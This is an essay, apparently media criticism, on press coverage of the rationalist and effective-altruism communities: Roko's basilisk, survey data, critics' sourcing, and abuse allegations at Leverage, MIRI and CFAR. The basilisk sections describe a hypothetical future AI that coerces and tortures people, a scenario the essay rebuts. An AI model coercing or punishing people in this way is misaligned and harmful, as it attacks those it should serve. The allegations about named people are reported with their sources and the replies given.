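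By that autumn, a writer could use the name "Roko's basilisk" with little of the original argument. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) is about rich investors who supposedly hope to become "digital gods" by funding AI, though Roko's post argued against building the kind of AI they want. The essay calls their attitude "cult-like".

### From one person's nightmares to several breakdowns

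One detail changed a good deal along the way. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reprints a passage by Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who in turn quotes *Slate* on the harm that Roko's post did. The sentence has a traceable ancestry:

| Date | Where it appeared | The harm described |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Roko's post, quoted by the Alignment Forum | "one person at SIAI was severely worried", with "terrible nightmares" |
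| July 2010 | Yudkowsky's deletion notice, kept on RationalWiki's page | "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" |
| July 2012 | *New York Observer* | "a reader had a nervous breakdown", given as a rumour |
| July 2014 | *Slate*, quoted by West Coast Stat Views | nightmares for "several LessWrong users", brought "to the point of breakdown" |

SIAI was the Singularity Institute, so the person first described as having nightmares was somebody at the organisation, not an ordinary reader of the forum. *Slate* attributed its version to Yudkowsky, who had written of "readers" in the plural. LessWrong's defenders are therefore too quick to treat the whole chain of retellings as an exaggeration of one person's nightmares. The emails to RationalWiki also make it likely that several people were upset. But the detail of the nightmares comes from Roko, and neither his surviving words nor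 Yudkowsky's mention a breakdown. The nearest precedent for that claim is the *Observer*'s rumour.

Later writers dropped the remaining caution. One encyclopedia entry claimed that Yudkowsky himself said some readers had suffered nervous breakdowns. Grunge's *Roko's Basilisk* credited *Slate* for the claim that "uproar and stress in users" led to the post's deletion, though it was up for less than four hours. Brown did warn that some people who fear AI "will say they don't believe in any version of it". The blogger at West Coast Stat Views reprinted the warning, then asked what "actually terrorized all these True Believers".

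### Did LessWrong believe it?

When the ban ended, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote a rebuttal of the coverage. He argued that commenters had promptly rejected Roko's reasoning, that nobody had produced an example of anyone using it to raise money, and that the site's own moderation was largely to blame for the myth. Bensinger had an obvious interest, but readers can check his claims against figures from the community's 2016 census, which included a set of questions about the basilisk.

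The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that of the 1,469 people who answered whether they thought Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 (71.8%) said no and 75 (5.1%) said yes. The other 339 (23.1%) chose an awkwardly worded middle option, that the argument was correct but its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Eight of the 75 believers also said they didn't know what the basilisk was. A few percent of people will agree with nearly anything in a poll, so the number of real believers was probably even smaller.

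Fear was more common than belief. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of those said it was only because they worried about everything. According to the analysis, 93.8% of the people who worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure includes 714 people who had never worried. Among the 804 who had, the figure is 88%. The other 93 had worried for a day or longer, eight of them for more than a month. About 13% of respondents considered thought experiments of this kind dangerous at least partly for reasons of decision theory, well above the share who believed in Roko's version.

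Two other claims had little support. Autistic respondents were somewhat likelier to have felt anxious, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder made a much larger difference, so "referendum on autism" was both unkind and a poor guess. Believers in the basilisk had given MIRI $6,601 in all, about 5% of the reported total, which matches their share of the respondents, although they were about twice as likely as others to have donated.

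The survey was voluntary and took place six years after the event, and it was unlikely to include anyone the basilisk had driven away from LessWrong in 2010. It is still much better evidence than the articles offered, since their writers mostly inferred belief in the basilisk from the ban.

Yudkowsky has said he never thought Roko's scenario was right. On Reddit in 2014 he wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled at him, called him an idiot, and then deleted" the post. He had worried that "some unknown variant" of the idea might work, and saw no benefit in spreading it. His writing from 2010 partly supports this account. In his deletion notice, he wrote that the damage to readers would justify removal even if the issues discussed "failed to be true, which is hopefully the case". But he had also lamented that people could be clever enough to have "a genuinely dangerous thought" and not clever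 enough to keep quiet about it. Auerbach and others could reasonably read that as alarm about the basilisk itself, particularly since Yudkowsky had for years kept the forum from discussing what he meant.

### What the critics get right

RationalWiki's editors concede that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the basilisk, but object that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it." They are largely right. Yudkowsky did argue that a sufficiently exact copy of you would be you. He also defended adding up harms across people even when the result is repugnant. For example, he argued for torturing one person for fifty years to spare an enormous number of others a speck of dust in the eye. He had discussed this kind of blackmail at an institute workshop by March 2010, months before Roko posted.

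Roko was a prolific and respected user and an intern at the institute, and his own idea evidently frightened him. A few months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and put the chance of harm at about one in 500. Yudkowsky offered reassurances in 2014 "with some reluctance", because explaining why the basilisk fails might help somebody repair it. A reporter could accurately have written that the community's most influential writer took this class of idea seriously.

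LessWrong rejected the premises that make the basilisk threatening. A person can believe that a simulation of them would be them without believing that an AI has any reason to torture it, or that anyone today knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it. Philosophers also routinely show that a set of premises leads to an awful conclusion to argue that one of the premises must be wrong, and Roko was doing this to Yudkowsky's proposal for a friendly AI.

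The anecdote is even weaker as an argument about AI risk. Brown uses it this way when he ties the basilisk to Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on simulated people, timeless decision theory or an AI that punishes people. The machine in Roko's post is also the one we would get if the safety work succeeded.

### Why it lasts

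The story takes a paragraph to tell, and every part of it has a religious counterpart: an all-powerful judge, a sin of omission, eternal punishment and forbidden knowledge. RationalWiki's editors advise readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" (bargaining with someone you can only imagine) with "prayer". The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning secular commitments that take a religious form. Even a respondent to the 2016 survey called it a "Rational Devil", the counterpart to the superintelligent AI as "Rational Messiah". The resemblance is real and explains why the anecdote appeals to anyone already writing about a cult, but it doesn't show that many people believe the story.

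The anecdote also lets the reader take part. The person who brought it to MetaFilter joked that the thread had just put everyone reading it in danger of eternal torture. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, promised a "Banned" thought experiment "You Might Regret Reading About", nearly ten years after the ban had ended. Roko's post would probably have been forgotten without the ban, like most of the strange things people posted on LessWrong, but the ban made it a secret that only the site's critics were willing to share. Singler's reference list cites RationalWiki for Roko's original text because LessWrong had deleted it.

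Members noticed early that the ban on discussing the basilisk had drawn attention to it. In *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, their thread on the *Slate* article, one called the ban "pointless and ineffectual" and asked whether anyone was having nightmares yet. Another, writing after the *xkcd* comic, estimated that "probably a hundred more people" had heard of the basilisk because of Yudkowsky's reaction. Four years later, journalists mentioned the basilisk in their coverage of Elon Musk's love life.

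## Critics' websites and scholars as sources

A reporter who looks up the rationalist community will soon find Wikipedia and RationalWiki, and then a few people who have publicly criticised the community for years and who reply to emails. *Rationalist community*, a copy of Wikipedia's article from March 2026 hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the community's borders as "blurry and subject to debate", which gives a reporter little help in deciding whom to contact. It also mentions two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres.

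Critics can give reporters embarrassing old posts and terms to describe the community. They will also say on the record what a news reporter is not supposed to say in their own voice. Greg Epstein, the chaplain who told Metz how "cult-y" the rationalists were, appears again nine months later in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), where he calls Silicon Valley's futurist beliefs "much more of an influential religion" than most of the world's religions. Epstein has written a book on the subject and is a reasonable person to ask, but the articles should not be counted as independent findings when both quote him.

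### David Gerard's archive

The most active critic is David Gerard, a systems administrator who has also written two books against cryptocurrency. Sceptics founded RationalWiki in 2007 to debunk pseudoscience, usually by mocking it, and Gerard joined a year later. In *Reliable Sources*, the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains credits him with more than 30,000 edits there and more than 200,000 on Wikipedia, where he has been an administrator since 2004. TracingWoodgrains has many rationalist friends and warns readers that he isn't impartial. His explanations of Gerard's feelings are the least reliable part of his account, and the claims he supports with links to archived edits are the most reliable.

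Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010, wrote more than three thousand comments, and praised the intelligence of the people he met there. In his early RationalWiki article, he called most of LessWrong's essays "very interesting" and listed Yudkowsky's "personality cult" as the bad part. By 2014 he found much of LessWrong repellent, particularly its tolerance for arguments about race and IQ. He also posted on SneerClub, a Reddit forum for making fun of rationalists.

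A former regular like Gerard remembers what people wrote ten years ago and can find it, which a reporter with only a week can't do. Claims that come with links are also easy to check. But someone who collects a group's worst moments won't include its ordinary ones, and readers can't tell how much material the examples were chosen from.

Some of Gerard's material apparently reached the *New York Times*. After the newspaper published its February 2021 article on Scott Alexander, Gerard wrote that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and could "see the ghosts of what i sent". He also said that multiple sources backed up every phrase, and complained that the *Times* had put the story through a "mealymouthed centrist filter". If he was right, the newspaper checked what he sent and left out or softened much of it. Metz had reason to be wary, since he had reported critically on Gerard's conduct at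 Wikipedia years earlier. The only evidence that Gerard influenced the article is his own boast, and outsiders can't tell which passages came from him.

Gerard's next actions are better documented. He had become the most active editor of Alexander's Wikipedia page, and when other writers criticised the *Times* article, he argued that none of their responses counted as a reliable source. He was therefore helping to decide how Wikipedia would treat an article for which he had supplied background. Wikipedia's editors eventually voted to ban him from the subject of Alexander. Gerard had challenged his accusers to produce edits that proved a conflict of interest. In an earlier dispute he had argued that opposing a fringe movement is not equivalent to promoting one. That is a fair point about Scientology, which he had also campaigned against, but it doesn't apply to a personal feud. He declined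 to comment to TracingWoodgrains.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres supplied a word. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, from the research institute that Gebru founded, they coined it in 2023. The letters stand for:

- **Transhumanism**, the use of technology to escape the limits of the body, the mind and the normal lifespan.
- **Extropianism**, a movement of the 1990s that discussed mind uploading and life on several planets.
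- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that the singularity would be good and that people should help to bring it about.
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to people merging with their machines.
- **Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism**, the three that most news stories are about.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of companies' motive for trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can, comes from a way of thinking rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that eugenicists' prejudices survive among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

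The word spread quickly. Gebru used it often on social media, and Torres explained it to general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. By October 2026 it had reached a student newspaper at Imperial College London. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, used it to explain why an account linked to the Pentagon had announced that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

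Brennan's reply in Asterisk, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the concept can help "confused outsiders" follow what people in Silicon Valley are talking about. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist may accept the argument about dangerous AI and have no interest in living forever. Brennan is right. Reporters mostly write about particular people, and even an accurate history of where ideas came from can be a poor guide to what a particular person believes.

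The Religion News Service article from May 2026 shows how an established newsroom handled the framework. It was published after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The reporter interviewed Torres, drew on an encyclopedia entry Torres was about to publish, and sought responses from two people who reject the framework. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called it "highly polemical" and said it ignores parts of AI's history that don't fit. Brennan objected to being grouped with the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone. The article includes a reply from Torres to Lazar, but not to Brennan. The reporter also notes that Yudkowsky's praise of the singularity dates from 2000, whereas Kahn gave no dates for quotations of about the same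 age.

The article still leaves much of Torres's framework unexamined. It explains the movements in the acronym's order, so it introduces the rationalists as the fifth part of a faith. It supports the link to eugenics by noting that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist, and nobody in the article responds to the charge. It also lists effective altruists among Anthropic's founders and funders and quotes Torres calling it "essentially an EA company", but includes no comment from Anthropic.

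### The charge that effective altruism is a "dangerous cult"

Torres goes further outside the academic work. On 18 December 2025 they published a long newsletter article titled *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why*, and nine months later Torres restated the charge as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. The core of the argument is that the leaders asked other people to make sacrifices, lived very differently themselves, and misled followers and the public about it. Torres compares them to televangelists and offers evidence that includes the following:

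- MacAskill had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012, became his moral adviser and encouraged him to get rich in order to give the money away. Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison.
- Effective altruists publicised Bankman-Fried's humble way of life while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse.
- MacAskill told a television audience that he gave away half his income. He was promoting a book whose publicity budget ran to as much as $10 million, according to a whistleblower at a public relations firm.
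- The umbrella organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought a manor house near Oxford for about $18.5 million, and most members found out because Torres tweeted about it.

The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* contrasts the leaders' castles with members whose "spark slowly fades", and calculates that the price of the manor could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. That figure is too high because a building can be resold, but effective altruists can hardly object to the method. The combined charge is that the movement wore out its idealists, gave privileges to its leaders, and taught both that good consequences excuse nearly anything. If that is accurate, "cult" is not a silly word for the movement.

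Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Torres says that MacAskill and others intentionally lied about Bankman-Fried's modesty, but the fact that Bankman-Fried lived in the penthouse does not show that MacAskill knew about it. Torres also calls the purchase of the manor secret, but quotes an August 2022 *New Yorker* line that may refer to it. If it does, a national magazine had covered the purchase months before members discussed Torres's tweet that December.

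The best reply accepts most of the critics' facts but disputes what they show. The facts concern one donor and a handful of leaders, and the scholars who still use the word "cult" reserve it for groups that control their members. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy mosquito nets has no leader to obey and can leave by cancelling a direct debit. Members also questioned the purchase of the manor on the movement's own public forum. Intensity alone doesn't show that a group is a cult either. Brennan quotes Mike Blume, the once-unemployed resident of Benton House, who used to get out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. Blume looks back on the period as a big improvement in his life, though Torres might call that way of thinking indoctrination.

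That reply works better for donors than for people whose jobs, homes and friends all come from the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that a growing share of the movement's money goes to other effective altruists. If so, more people depend on the movement for a living, and Torres's warning deserves more weight in their case.

A reporter who quotes Torres should also tell readers what Torres is campaigning for, because "philosopher" alone is an incomplete description. Torres once wrote alongside well-known transhumanists and now identifies as an "ardent apostate". In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, published in November 2026, Torres asked for funding for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" that would try to influence progressives in Congress. This doesn't make the evidence false, and people who leave a movement often understand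 it well.

Critics of the community have been attacked too. A pseudonymous author attacked Torres in *Émile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment*. Torres replied in *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous* that the piece rearranged screenshots to mislead and was part of a coordinated harassment campaign. A reporter shouldn't rely on an anonymous opponent to judge Torres's character, just as they shouldn't rely on Gerard to judge Alexander's.

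### Critics who disagree with one another

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she sensibly advises journalists to ask who is giving each warning about AI, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She also finds useful documents, such as a 2024 comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. But her questions apply equally to people who profit from building AI, and she takes a side herself, writing that optimists "build" while doomsayers try to stop them "by any means necessary".

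*The Rationality Trap*, Weiss-Blatt's September 2025 essay on the community's psychological casualties, opens with a former MIRI researcher's published account and Bloomberg's 2023 reporting. Journalists can follow her links to first-hand testimony, but the essay itself contains only an opponent's selection from it.

Torres regards the quarrel between AI doomers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, as a family dispute within one religion. Weiss-Blatt disagrees, writing of the two camps, "They are not the same." Andreessen, whom Torres counts as a believer, responded to the attack on Altman's home by calling the doomers an "apocalypse cult" and posting a picture of Charles Manson.

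These critics differ just as much in their politics. Gerard in 2014 described effective altruists as "well-off libertarians congratulating each other". A column on the conservative site Townhall, titled *The Left's Cult of 'Effective Altruism' Will Doom America's AI Future*, uses "cult" for people who would slow AI down. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, finds "cult-like beliefs" in the industry's own sales pitch, and her opening example is the SpaceX share offering.

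Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, mainly questions whether predictions of superintelligence and space colonies are plausible. His 2025 book *More Everything Forever* argues that both are fantasies that suit billionaires, and he discussed its themes on a podcast in 2026. He is a useful source because he addresses whether the predictions are true as well as what kind of person believes them.

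These critics don't work as a team. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard once personally deleted Torres's Wikipedia article. They apply words like "cult" to different people for different reasons, so even though they are independent, a reporter can't treat their quotations as several sources confirming the same claim.

### Wikis that cite articles that cite wikis

Members of the community complain most about circular citation. A claim goes into a wiki on weak evidence, a journalist repeats it, and the wiki then cites the journalist. TracingWoodgrains traces one example in detail, about the connection between LessWrong and neoreaction. Neoreaction is an online far-right movement inspired by the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace democracy with hierarchy and one-man rule.

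1. From 2014 Gerard built up RationalWiki's article on neoreaction and added references to LessWrong.
2. In 2016 he spent six months helping his friend Elizabeth Sandifer with a book, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. Sandifer thanked him for pointing her to sources and cited RationalWiki's basilisk page.
3. Adam Riggio, a friend of a friend, wrote an essay about the book.
4. Gerard cited Riggio's essay in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong as a reliable source for the connection.
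5. He later added articles from Breitbart and the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that made a similar claim.

Public records support the whole sequence, but not the suggestion, which TracingWoodgrains presents as a guess, that Breitbart and the German newspaper took the claim from Gerard's wiki articles. The newspaper told him that two editors and a proofreader had read the piece and that the notes for it no longer existed.

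In 2019 a Wikipedia user complained about "repeating a lie often enough to get it into well-regarded sources". Gerard treated this as a conspiracy theory and asked for proof. He had already told LessWrong's users that sources referring back to him only showed he was an expert, but such circular sourcing is close to what the Wikipedia user was complaining about. Effective altruists have also joked about recycled criticism. The parody *Every anti-EA thinkpiece my impression of the Guardian* credits Elon Musk with inventing longtermism and mentions both Bankman-Fried and polyamory.

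Critics answer, with some justification, that journalists turned to them because insiders were defensive or silent. LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk made RationalWiki the main authority on it, and many effective altruists learned of their movement's manor from Torres. One reader who commented on the pseudonymous attack thought that nearly every major critical article on the movement linked to or quoted Torres. The reader argued that members could not just agree to make Torres irrelevant and would have to confront the arguments sooner or later. But some insiders did try to engage. In 2014 two effective altruists, one of them the future *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper, tried to improve RationalWiki's article on their movement, and its editors reversed the changes.

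A claim can also be partly right even when its sourcing is circular. TechCrunch had accurately reported that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on LessWrong. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute until 2012, became a neoreactionary, though he told TracingWoodgrains that he had hidden his politics from colleagues and lost his friends when he stopped hiding them. A survey that Gerard himself once cited found that under 2% of the site's members were neoreactionaries. One reader who appreciated TracingWoodgrains's investigation still thought he had understated the connection. The reader pointed to Yarvin's party after Manifest, a forecasting conference at Lighthaven, and a reporter could check that evidence by asking the guests.

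## Former members and the investigations of abuse

Critics such as Gerard and Torres mostly work from documents, but the most serious evidence of harm came from people who had lived or worked in the community and described it online, sometimes years after leaving. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi and Jessica Taylor published long accounts of psychological damage at organisations with rationalist roots. Early in 2023 two magazines investigated abuse in the same circles, and both drew on sources who had already posted about their experiences.

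### Zoe Curzi and Leverage Research

Leverage Research, where Curzi had worked, hoped to improve the world by first improving its own staff. Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded it in 2011, and many employees lived together in an apartment building in Oakland. In 2013 its team organised the first effective altruism conference. Employees practised "charting", drawing diagrams of a person's beliefs and goals to find the source of an unwanted habit, and later bodywork, a kind of touch therapy. According to the LessWrong post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, Leverage expected employees to have charting sessions with a trainer, who both assessed their job performance and acted as their therapist.

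Curzi published her account on Medium on 13 October 2021, according to the EA Forum. It was more than 8,000 words long. *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (Laurenson, 2026) quotes some of its most alarming passages. Curzi wrote of many months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded", and of praying for hours most nights to get rid of "demons" she felt she had picked up from colleagues. "If this sounds insane, it's because it was," she added. She also had symptoms of post-traumatic stress and many of the after-effects listed as common in people who leave cults. Brennan explains that "demon" began as a metaphor for a mental process that one person could pass to another through small unconscious signals. Many of the researchers later came to believe in the occult more literally.

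Parts of Curzi's account have good support. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 confirmed much of it, including work weeks of about 80 hours and a plan to turn the staff into "Elon Musk type figures". This visitor never heard any talk of demons, but 2014 was well before the worst period. The visitor had commented anonymously for years, and as soon as they started commenting openly, they got an email saying that Anders had been guessing which anonymous posts were theirs. This helps explain why so few people spoke up sooner.

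In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, a Leverage employee, called a meeting about the safety of bodywork. Laurenson reports that colleagues described panic attacks, paralysis and persistent unpleasant visions. Crotteau wanted to slow the research. She says Anders rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment, while he says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

Other details are in dispute. Several former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported Curzi but found some of what she wrote about other people inaccurate. They admitted using the word "séance", for example, but said Curzi had misrepresented the activity. Curzi also believed that at least one person had a "full-on psychic break". Laurenson contacted the person Curzi probably meant, who denied it, and a boss who had noticed nothing wrong. Laurenson concluded that there was little evidence of psychotic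 breaks at Leverage. A former intern objected that several people had clearly had them. Laurenson pointed out that nobody claims an official diagnosis, but that doesn't settle the matter, because colleagues mostly handled these crises among themselves.

Two professional fact-checkers reviewed Laurenson's article. She discloses that one of her main sources is a close friend and that she has herself sensed things that seemed "demonic" around former employees. Her facts are probably more reliable than her suggestion that the group may have stumbled on something real.

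Anders, Leverage's founder, had closed most of the organisation in 2019. After Curzi's post, he ran an internal inquiry and published its findings in 2022. The inquiry attributed many of the bad experiences to an intense and unusual project and to "the challenges inherent to psychological self-improvement". Some participants, including Crotteau, felt that it "whitewashed" what had happened.

### Jessica Taylor, MIRI and CFAR

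Within a week of Curzi's post, Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published a companion to it on LessWrong, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). A community member had written that established rationalist groups had norms that prevented what happened at Leverage from happening in them. Taylor thought this was "definitely false".

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world, and for several days she was afraid to move in case she hurt somebody. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two weeks in a halfway house, and then was severely depressed for months. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric institutions, and of two suicides in the wider Berkeley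 community.

Taylor connected her delusions to her working life. In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to think that human-level AI might be close, and the institute became secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post about when such AI might arrive, saying that public discussion could bring it sooner and put everyone in danger. After more than a year of being told that a blog post might help to destroy the world, she came to believe that her own thoughts could destroy it. This plausibly explains the content of her delusions, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the illness, given the drugs.

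Taylor's post is limited as confirmation of Curzi's because she went through Curzi's account point by point and used it to prompt her memory. Some of the similarity between the two comes from that method. Some of the people who had breakdowns had never worked for MIRI or CFAR, and Taylor said this made it hard to hold the organisations responsible.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. Taylor added other people's corrections in brackets. One concerned a CFAR instructor who had agreed with her that the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR at the time, said that some people did have this plan, but that people who didn't change themselves were usually accepted.

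Scott Alexander's reply did more to change readers' minds. He wrote that most, and maybe all, of the people who had become psychotic were involved with either Ziz's group or a circle around Michael Vassar, the former Singularity Institute president whom *Harper's* had written about. He said Vassar's circle encouraged people to distrust MIRI and CFAR and to take psychedelics, and discouraged them from seeing psychiatrists. Alexander, a psychiatrist, admitted that he was biased and had no hard evidence for all of this. A pseudonymous commenter wrote that at least four people who had worked with CFAR or MIRI had psychotic episodes without having listened to Vassar's ideas. Someone at CFAR replied that they didn't know who the commenter meant.

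Taylor answered Alexander two months later in *Occupational Infohazards*. By then, her first post had fallen from more than 200 points before his comment to 61, while the comment had 382. Yudkowsky was among those who thought that leaving out Vassar's role was a serious omission. But Alexander's explanation doesn't clear the organisations entirely. Hearing frightening ideas at work for a year can make someone more open to them outside work, and Alexander also said that Vassar's circle recruited from MIRI's and CFAR's social network.

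Writers who cite a post as evidence tend to leave out such details. Weiss-Blatt opens *The Rationality Trap* with Taylor joining MIRI, moves directly to the psychotic break two years later, and quotes the line about "demonic powers". The opening omits the psychedelics, which Taylor mentioned in the same sentence as the date of the break.

### *Time* on sexual misconduct

In November 2022 Keerthana Gopalakrishnan wrote on the EA Forum that the culture of effective altruism was hostile to women. Men at informal gatherings had pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous relationships, and there had also been an incident of harassment that she declined to describe publicly. One commenter called the post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment". Gopalakrishnan took the post down. Three months later TIME published an investigation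 by Charlotte Alter that opened with Gopalakrishnan's story.

Alter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct that ranged from harassment to sexual assault. Alter checked their accounts with other people involved and with friends they had told soon afterwards, and compared them with documents and screenshots from the time. Gopalakrishnan and the AI researcher Sonia Joseph spoke under their own names, while many others stayed anonymous because a small number of people controlled the jobs they wanted. Alter didn't name the accused men, at the request of women who feared retaliation.

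| Allegation in *Time* | Support it printed | Reply or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In 2018 a man nearly twice Joseph's age told her over dinner that "pedophilic relationships" were a good way to transfer knowledge | Joseph's roommate confirmed hearing about it at the time | No reply printed; unresolved |
| The same man had tried to put his penis in the mouth of a woman he was dating while she slept | The woman's own account | No reply printed; unresolved |
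| An influential figure put up a job candidate in his own home and told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her | The woman's own account | Later that month a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism's umbrella organisation said he was the man, apologised and left its board |
| The co-leader of a San Francisco group house committed sexual misconduct against an ex-girlfriend and climbed into a female co-leader's bed without her consent | Police confirmed that both women had filed reports | He denied both allegations; he gave up his role in the house |

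The San Francisco case is the best documented, because Alter obtained the Google Doc in which the household discussed it. One person asked how to live with somebody who might have done something horrible. Another replied that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with such a person was between 27% and 96%. Those figures are correct for a household of about 31 people, but they estimate the chance that at least one housemate has assaulted somebody, before anyone makes an accusation. The residents had accounts from two women about one particular man, and they needed to work out whether those accounts were true.

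The household brought in a mediator, Aurora Quinn-Elmore. The female co-leader recalled her saying that the worst possible outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that nobody should ever go to the police. Alter reported that Quinn-Elmore had also dealt with a separate complaint against a man she was dating. Quinn-Elmore said that people had misrepresented her words, that she believed all the women, and that she didn't consider the separate complaint an official mediation. She often advised against involving the police because it could retraumatise people. She admitted that she hadn't handled any of the situations perfectly.

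Julia Wise, who worked on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the movement's main response. She had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to much more serious matters. She said it was hard to compare this with the rest of society because the movement had no list of members. She also pointed out that some of the accused were not very involved and had attended an event a couple of years earlier. This may be true of many complaints, but the man who resigned was on the board responsible for her employer.

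Alter quoted a post in which Wise listed considerations on both sides of such cases, including "take action against bad behavior" and "give people a second or third chance". She contrasted this approach with the #MeToo movement's call to believe women. Weighing the harm of a false accusation against the harm of ignoring a true one is reasonable, and most employers try to do it. It becomes a problem when the people judging know the accused socially or professionally, which the women in the article said was often the case.

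Alter's evidence on polyamory includes direct testimony about pressure. Several women said polyamory gave men who controlled careers a respectable way to recruit younger women, and one described a man with senior roles at two organisations who met her at a conference when she was an undergraduate. Alter also mentions an interview in which the philosopher Peter Singer "seemed to endorse" polyamory, and a blog post about harems apparently by Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, but neither is evidence that anybody felt pressured.

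### Bloomberg on fear as an excuse

Bloomberg Businessweek published Ellen Huet's feature "The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession" on 7 March 2023. Huet interviewed eight women at different levels of the community and reported that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" there. Many of the women had come for the ideas and ended up in a social scene of group-house parties and chat groups with hundreds of members. Joseph was one of these eight and also one of the seven women in the other investigation, so the two together draw on at most fourteen women.

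The two reporters explained the problem differently. Alter's sources blamed the large number of men, the overlap between work and private life, and polyamory. Huet put more weight on the fear of AI. She argued that the expectation of doom made it hard to care about anything else, and that opportunists used it to excuse abuse. She also retold the breakdown Taylor had described on LessWrong as an example of what such fear can do.

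Taylor's account supports the claim that these ideas can frighten people badly. The claim that abusers used them as an excuse needs other evidence, and Brennan later found some. Brent Dill, whom Brennan calls an "alleged rapist", led a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus. He persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once his depression lifted. Anyone who judged actions only by their consequences could then conclude that helping him justified any personal sacrifice, including sex. The excuse here was the good Dill would do for the world, which needn't involve AI.

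Dill also had ties to CFAR, and in 2018 former partners accused him of abusing them. Huet reported that a CFAR committee had earlier investigated claims against him and largely cleared him. After an outcry, CFAR apologised, dissolved the committee and banned him from its events.

People were still arguing about the case three years later, in the LessWrong thread on Curzi. One commenter claimed that CFAR's representatives had noticed bad things and let them continue. Another replied that CFAR had said publicly that its leaders had not known, had acted quickly once they did, and should have found out sooner. Salamon wrote that she "should've been much quicker on the uptake about Brent". Nobody in the thread produced evidence that settled what CFAR's leaders had known before the accusations became public.

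### Abuse, structure and the word "cult"

Alter and Huet reported that people were abused and suggested that the community's structure made this more likely. Some of the people they and others quote go further and compare the community to a cult. A reader can accept that the abuse happened and still doubt the other two claims, because they need different kinds of evidence.

There is strong evidence of serious misconduct, and the best of it comes from people who had reason to deny it. The trustee identified himself. CFAR admitted that it had failed in its handling of Dill. Anders told Laurenson that "the worst thing I've done" was to have a secret romance with one colleague while he was involved with another, who was also his employee. Other allegations, such as the one about the New York dinner, remain unresolved, but they don't weaken these cases.

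Several of Leverage's arrangements give reason to think that the same people would have been safer under a different structure. Its leaders controlled the buildings where many employees lived, and foreign employees' visas depended on their jobs. An employee who fell out with a trainer could therefore lose a therapist, a manager, a home and, if foreign, the right to stay in the country. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, and that one major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

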